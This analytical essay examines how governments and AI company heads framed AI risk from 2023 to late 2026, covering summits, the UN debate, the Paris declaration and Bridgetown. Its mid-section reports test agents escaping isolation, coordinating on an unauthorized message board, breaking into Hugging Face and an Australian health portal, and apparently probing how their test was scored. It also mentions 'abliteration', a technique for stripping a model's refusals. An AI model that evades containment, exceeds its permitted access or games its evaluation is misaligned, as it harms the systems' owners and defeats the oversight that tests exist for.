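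China's leaders talk about the race less openly. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping launched an initiative on AI governance that called for human control of AI and opposed technological monopolies. In Paris, China promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, arguing that wide access would spread the benefits (Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025)). Giving models away is also a sensible way to compete with American companies that charge for theirs, so this appeal to the common benefit can serve a national strategy, as Baruch's speech did in 1946.

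Some company leaders have framed AI both as an extinction risk and as a contest with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement. In 2024 Altman called for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from dominating AI, and in January 2025 Amodei argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. These positions are compatible, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could reasonably want the most careful developer to reach the dangerous stage first. Each executive also has a commercial reason to believe that his own company is the most careful developer.

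Enormous stakes can support either restraint or speed, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose American officials count a lasting Chinese lead as a loss of 10 and a global catastrophe as a loss of 100. If the United States slows down alone, the chance of a Chinese lead rises by 30 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 3. The chance of catastrophe falls by only 2 points, because China keeps building, and this reduces the expected loss by 2. Slowing down alone would therefore increase the total expected loss, so the officials decide against it.

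Suppose a speech convinces them that AI is ten times as important as they had thought. If both losses grow tenfold, slowing down alone would lose them 30 and save them 20, so their decision would be the same. The speech strengthens the case for restraint only if it makes catastrophe look worse relative to losing the race. In this example, the loss from catastrophe would have to exceed 150 if the loss from a Chinese lead stayed at 10. A leader who says that AI will decide the fate of nations and also that it could end humanity makes both losses look larger.

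The case for racing is strongest when the alternative is unilateral restraint. If the United States held its companies back and China did not, dangerous systems would still be built, and the more cautious government would have less influence over their design and might lack the tools to defend itself against their misuse. A lead can also leave time for caution, since a developer a year ahead could spend six months testing a model and still be first. And a rival's promise to stop may be worth little, because software is easy to copy and hide.

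Advocates of a treaty reply that this compares racing with only one of its alternatives. If both countries slowed down under inspection, neither would hand the other a lead. In the example above, the chance of catastrophe might then fall by 10 points instead of 2, though some of AI's benefits would be delayed. Inspectors could not easily monitor ideas, but training the largest models requires huge numbers of specialized chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and these are hard to conceal. Advocates also argue that if a developer cannot control the system it builds, its country does not control the future either and so has not won the race.

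The reply also casts doubt on the idea that a leading country will use its lead to be cautious. A lead protects people only if that country slows down near the end, when winning looks closest and its rivals may be catching up. Every public promise to win gives those rivals a reason to go faster, which shortens the lead.

Both arguments are sound within their limits. The race argument is a good reason for a country not to stop alone, but it does not show that two countries could not stop together. The case for mutual limits depends on inspections that neither government has accepted, and none of the four summit texts provides for one state to inspect another's data centres. The two countries would also have to settle who goes first. To avoid that problem, some campaigners want the United States and China to promise in advance to halt unsafe training once tests show that developers are close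 to losing control. Such a promise would require little of either country today. Critics fear that both would race to that point before finding out whether either would stop.

### Why the tone changed

Elections, the most obvious explanation, cannot account for how the change of subject began. The Seoul texts already referred to the coming "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, before Sunak lost office that July and Donald Trump won the American presidency that November. Von der Leyen and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, were in office throughout, and their language changed as well. Macron told the Paris audience that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The change of American president probably explains why the United States refused to sign in Paris. Shivaram (2025),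 in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, reported Vance's speech as a departure from the previous administration, and Vance mocked the first summit's title.

Commercial interest played a part, though its influence is hard to date. Companies pledged €150 billion of the European investment that von der Leyen announced. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift", but this does not show that business influenced the speech. Businesses also had an interest in AI in 2023, when company heads signed the extinction statement and Sunak said that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. By 2025, more money was at stake and more governments were competing for it.

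The warnings may have seemed premature because people had used AI models for two years without a catastrophe. Yet von der Leyen counted three new generations of more powerful models in little more than a year, the kind of progress that the signatories of the 2023 statement had feared. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones and was reportedly much cheaper to train. Its success suggested that no country had secured the lead, and von der Leyen similarly said that global leadership was "still up for grabs". DeepSeek's model may have made the language in Paris more competitive, but France had chosen the summit's theme months earlier.

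There is less evidence for fatigue with alarm. Critics objected to the emphasis on extinction from the start, before anyone had time to tire of it, because they disagreed with the government's priorities. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported in October 2023 that experts thought the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms already occurring. Experiments have not found that warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about immediate harms. Officials may have tired of the subject even if voters did not, but showing this would require their private papers.

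The choice of host explains more than any of these. Britain had recruited respected AI researchers and had privileged access to companies' models, so it could hope to lead on safety testing. France wanted investment in European AI, and Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. India spoke for countries that mostly do not build frontier models and worry about being left without access to them. France and India also gathered far more signatories than Britain and South Korea, and most of the newcomers had more to gain from cheap AI than from limits on a handful of American and Chinese companies. No permanent secretariat or treaty bound the summits to the work begun in Seoul, so the next host could change the subject by writing a new agenda.

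## AI at the United Nations and after, September to December 2026

In February 2026 governments endorsed a declaration in Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". By September leaders were warning one another at the United Nations that people might lose control of AI. The most obvious reason for the change is that in July, agents OpenAI was testing (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

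Experts and company heads then issued warnings. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports that a UN-backed scientific panel on AI said on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling". That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower development. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead, as Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) credits both the incidents and the insiders' warnings with making AI a major topic at the General Assembly. The effects of the incidents and the warnings are hard to separate because the insiders had seen the incidents too.

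### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Also on 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It is less than a page long and has all three parts of the story that the Copenhagen School described: a threat, a point of no return and a way out.

The leaders describe a milder threat than the 2023 statements did, writing of "serious risks to safety and security" without mentioning extinction or catastrophe. But their evidence is stronger. In 2023 politicians could cite only what experts feared, while these leaders could point to AI systems that had recently evaded test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. A sceptical government could check that claim, unlike a forecast of extinction.

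The point of no return is the weakest part, because the leaders give no date or level of capability after which it would be too late. They say that "industry, governments and society must act now" and that the pace of development could outrun people's ability to manage the risks. They also say that acting now is necessary "to realise AI's potential", so the haste is partly to secure the benefits. Before Copenhagen, Gordon Brown's warning of "fewer than 50 days" was far more dramatic. The vaguer wording avoids the embarrassment of a missed deadline, but it also leaves governments without the kind of shared threshold that helped players coordinate in the laboratory games.

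The proposed solution consists of three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

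Each request left a difficult decision to someone else. The leaders addressed the request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. They did not say which capabilities would trigger a meeting, who would measure them or what states would have to do once they met. Ministers had promised in Seoul in 2024 to work on such thresholds, and more than two years later the leaders were still asking for an institution that could use them. Still, the call went further than its mild tone suggests, because no declaration from the earlier summits had raised the idea of an international body with a role in verification.

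The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The number of signatory states had risen to 32 by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the call came out, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

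This looks like the nuclear ban treaty, whose supporters were mostly countries without nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. It fits Britain and France less well, since both were planning their own initiatives and signed a more detailed text seven weeks later. A government that wants to lead on a subject may not want to sign another country's appeal.

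Signing also committed the leaders to very little, since they did not promise to test a model, pass a law or pay for the new institution. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but said the urgency required "practical solutions". He wanted every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on self-improving AI and bar from its market any company that broke basic safety rules.

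### Company heads before the Security Council

The General Assembly's annual debate opened the next day. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the danger was "technology without accountability" and called for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. President Donald Trump said the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He wanted to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", though he promised to watch it closely. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also reports different concerns from other leaders. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, objected to the power of a few technology companies, and South Korea's Lee Jae Myung worried that AI's benefits would be shared unequally. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted public bodies to be able to audit models, but acknowledged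 that a race to build them was under way and said France intended to take part.

On 23 September the Security Council met at France's request to discuss AI. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the heads of AI companies asking governments to control the technology their companies were building. Amodei told the Council that, if managed poorly, AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, for ways to verify what models can do, and for common testing standards.

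Few appeals on behalf of humanity have come from the people creating the danger. When the Council debated climate change, island states and European ministers gave the warnings, and no oil company asked for limits. The nearest precedent is DuPont, which supported controls on CFCs once it expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no substitute to sell, but rules that bound every developer would let each of them slow down without falling behind. They might also gain if costly rules kept smaller rivals out. Their warnings could be sincere and still serve their interests.

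Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, who had been Brown's climate secretary at the Copenhagen summit, told the Council that the company heads were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world", and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". His argument relied on the company heads' authority, and the Copenhagen School thought a speaker's authority was one of the conditions that made a security claim easier to accept.

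The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the dawn of the atomic age. "Just as with the atom back then," he said, the international community had to regulate AI to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. He was more likely thinking of later arrangements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, than of 1946. Those arrangements are a model for containing a technology more than for stopping a race at the start. A comparison with 1946 would be unfortunate, because the Baruch Plan failed and an arms race followed.

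Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance of AI in Delhi, replied for the United States. He did not call worries about controlling AI baseless, but said they were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. As in the climate vote of 2021, the dispute was mostly over what to do about the danger and who should decide, which more warnings could not settle. The United States can veto any order from the Council, so its refusal ruled out binding measures there.

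China's ambassador, Fu Cong, instead warned against countries "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing others to choose sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He asked governments to promote open-source models, which is also how Chinese companies compete. China spoke against blocs and American dominance but did not rule out international rules. Promoting open-source models, however, conflicts with part of what Amodei and the European governments wanted, because nobody can recall a model or add safeguards to it after thousands of people have downloaded it.

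Guterres tried to use the language of rivalry to argue against the AI race. That Wednesday, he said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). The phrase presents each country's attempt to win as a loss for all, including the winner, but neither of the two leading powers adopted it.

### American language after the speech

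Trump became less dismissive of AI risk during the autumn, but his position on international rules did not change. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". After his UN speech that month, he hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on safety. In early October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

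In two months he had gone from denying the danger to accepting that some of it needed managing. This counts as attention, and perhaps as partial acceptance of the warning. His condition about China is a version of the race frame, but it leaves room for a limit that binds both countries equally, since that would not put the United States behind. His rejection of a "globalist scheme" and of robust regulation removes most of that room. The cause of the shift is unclear. More incidents came to light in October, a congressional election was approaching, and his advisers may have disagreed with one another.

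In early December, *Newsweek* reported, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban. According to the magazine *Reason*, a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Sanders asked for the kind of exceptional measure that the word "emergency" implies, whereas many climate emergency declarations required little of the governments that made them. He also used the national label to argue for restraint, so describing a danger to the nation does not have to lead to a race. But Congress has not passed the bill, and an American ban without a Chinese one would face the strongest objection to slowing down alone.

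### Paris, with a different subject

On 9 November, Macron hosted talks at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people attended in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Six governments signed the resulting declaration that day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were also on the list, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

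The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) uses less alarming language than the company heads had used in New York. Its stated aim is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which presents safety as a condition for using AI widely. That wording suits companies that sell models and governments that want economic growth. It also avoids the choice between safety and opportunity that US Vice President J. D. Vance had set out in Paris in February 2025.

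The new declaration is very different, though, from the text that France produced at that summit. In 2025 the only specific risks that governments promised to keep addressing concerned "information integrity". The new declaration names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "loss of control". France was the host under the same president both times, so the choice of host, which explains much about the earlier summits, cannot explain this difference. The incidents of 2026 are a more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because France wrote the 2025 text for almost sixty countries and the new one for a small group of willing governments and companies, who could agree on stronger words.

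The commitments are mostly technical. The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to have ways to shut them down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All of them promise to share information about incidents, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with this.

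These promises could matter later because governments cannot agree on a limit if each measures AI capabilities differently, just as they could not have regulated CFCs without an agreed scientific assessment. But the declaration sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, so a developer could carry out every evaluation, publish the results and go on building a more dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text "lacks teeth".

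The versions that governments published differ by one word. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Nobody has explained the difference, which may be only an editing slip. Either way, the commitments that follow include outside evaluation of models, "as appropriate", but do not let one state inspect another's data centres. American and Soviet delegates disagreed over this kind of access in 1946.

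The signatories also promise to preserve the benefits of open models, which anyone can download, while acknowledging the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. How to balance the two is unresolved, and is likely to be one of the hardest subjects if China ever joins talks on common rules.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks, but the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Other American companies supported it. A government that refused a nuclear or climate agreement usually kept its arsenal or industries out of it too, but AI companies can promise some restraint directly. A promise about shutdown mechanisms may have practical effects even if Washington opposes international rules, though it is voluntary and a company under pressure from a rival can reinterpret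 it.

Macron later proposed putting pressure on those who had stayed out. In a video message on 23 November, he argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the declaration's principles (allAfrica, 2026). The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly. A market rule could reach American and Chinese companies without their governments' consent. But the declaration contains no such rule, and signatories that introduced one would risk American retaliation.

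### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

The United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organizers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. They excluded military uses of AI from the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". When he spoke to reporters at the close, he asked governments only to "begin discussions" on one. He said the framework should include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not do this work. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said before the meeting, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries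 would use the framework to build their own safety systems.

A one-year target gives negotiators a deadline, and observers can see whether governments meet it. In that respect it is more useful than a prediction that the world has a year left. But the framework is voluntary, and governments that miss the target face no penalty. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", but members had not yet chosen the successor, who need not adopt his timetable.

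He had also broadened his description of the danger. In Bridgetown he said that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. He added that he did not want to stop innovation or "spread fear". This framing gives governments a reason to act even if they think extinction is unlikely, because their own authority is at stake. It may appeal less to the United States, whose companies are gaining much of that power.

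Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit produced a "Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity". Despite the name, it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computer chips and backed an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had acted on the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. As in Delhi, however, a larger role for developing countries brought more emphasis on access to AI.

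Access and safety overlap more than they did in Delhi. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could not detect an intruding AI agent, let alone test the model behind it. But providing chips and training to poorer countries does not limit what developers in California or Hangzhou build, and governments find it easier to agree on this aid than on limits for developers.

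### What Mottley carried over from the climate talks

The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, became known internationally through climate diplomacy. In Glasgow in 2021 she said 2°C of warming would be "a death sentence" for island states, according to Americas Quarterly. The AI summit opened the day after COP31 ended without an overall agreement. Standing beside Mottley on 22 November, Guterres said governments had "failed to rise to the level of ambition this crisis demands" (allAfrica, 2026).

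Mottley applied the climate argument about who should pay to AI. When an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, she said it should. Island states have sought similar compensation for climate damage for decades, with limited success. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) records that she also mentioned the climate fund for loss and damage in Bridgetown and complained about how little Nepal had received from it after a disaster. Verum Signal judged her figure of $20 million too low because Nepal had secured a second grant of the same size.

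Liability may be easier to establish for AI than for climate change, because investigators can sometimes trace an intrusion to one company's agent, as they did at Hugging Face. The Paris declaration recognizes the need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", partly to give companies legal certainty. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, rich countries resisted any mention of liability that could be used against them. Mottley's demand therefore has a better starting point this time, though no government has yet created a right to compensation.

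She also repeated the island states' complaint that they seldom get a say "in the rules that affect them". Barbados chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries, and she cited its size when a reporter asked about enforceable rules for AI. The group gives her an existing coalition to mobilize. Twelve days before the summit, she had said of climate finance that "pledges are not payments" (Williams, 2026, *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline*). It would be hard for the promises made in Paris and Bridgetown to meet the same test.

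One of her demands had no close parallel in the climate talks. She wanted countries that buy access to AI models to have a "kill switch" to cut off that access in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados cannot switch off another country's power stations, but as a customer it could refuse a model. A switch would give small states control over their own dependence on AI, though it would not protect them from an agent that someone else was running abroad.

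Mottley said that unguarded AI would threaten "national security", but she did not use the language of death that she had used about climate change. Rising seas could end an island state, while the risk that AI poses to humanity is no greater for Barbados than for anyone else. She also argued that governments should legislate because they were already late, saying that "the horse has already bolted from the stables", whereas the usual claim is that this is the last moment to act.

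### What the alarm has obtained so far

The clearest gain is attention. Gill said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. Comparing with 2017, before ChatGPT existed, exaggerates the effect of the past year, and a count for 2025 would be more useful. Far fewer governments have put their names to anything. The 32 states behind the Finnish–Norwegian call make up about a sixth of the UN's 193 members, and the 18 leaders Macron counted represent fewer than a tenth.

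Governments and companies have also agreed to cooperate on evaluating models and reporting incidents, which is more than they had done in Delhi. They have not agreed to limit the capabilities of any model, to accept inspectors in their data centres or to stop when tests show a particular danger. Neither the United States nor China has joined even the mild September call or the Paris declaration. The alarm of autumn 2026 has so far produced no demanding commitments from the states that matter most.

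It is doubtful how much of the rest came from language. Leaders had heard warnings of extinction since 2023, yet their texts grew milder until early 2026. The texts grew stronger again after AI agents broke into real systems, and the September call lists those break-ins first in its evidence. According to a later report in *Information Age*, the Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal for its Medicare health data. Australia's prime minister was among the first to sign the call, but he may have done so before he knew of the breach, so even this connection is uncertain. The order of events suggests that the incidents did more than the warnings to revive the subject.

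The incidents did not determine how governments responded, though. Trump knew, or could have known, about the Hugging Face break-in when he called fears of AI a hoax. Officials and company heads had to explain why a break-in during a test mattered to governments that had never heard of the platform. Their earlier warnings may have helped people understand the event, much as scientists' earlier work on CFCs helped people understand the ozone hole. Nobody can yet test this properly, because the private records that would show what changed officials' minds are closed.

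A few months is too short a time to judge lasting effects. Ten weeks after the 1988 Toronto conference, an observer could not have known that a climate treaty would follow in four years, or that it would lack binding cuts. Attention to AI could fade if no further serious incident occurs, or a worse one could make governments accept limits they now reject.

The next large opportunity is the G20, to which both the United States and China belong. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement there. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards, and British officials repeated the plan after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Because the G20 works by consensus, Washington and Beijing would both have to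 accept the text, and Britain could not have willing governments sign first and others join later, as happened in September and in Paris.
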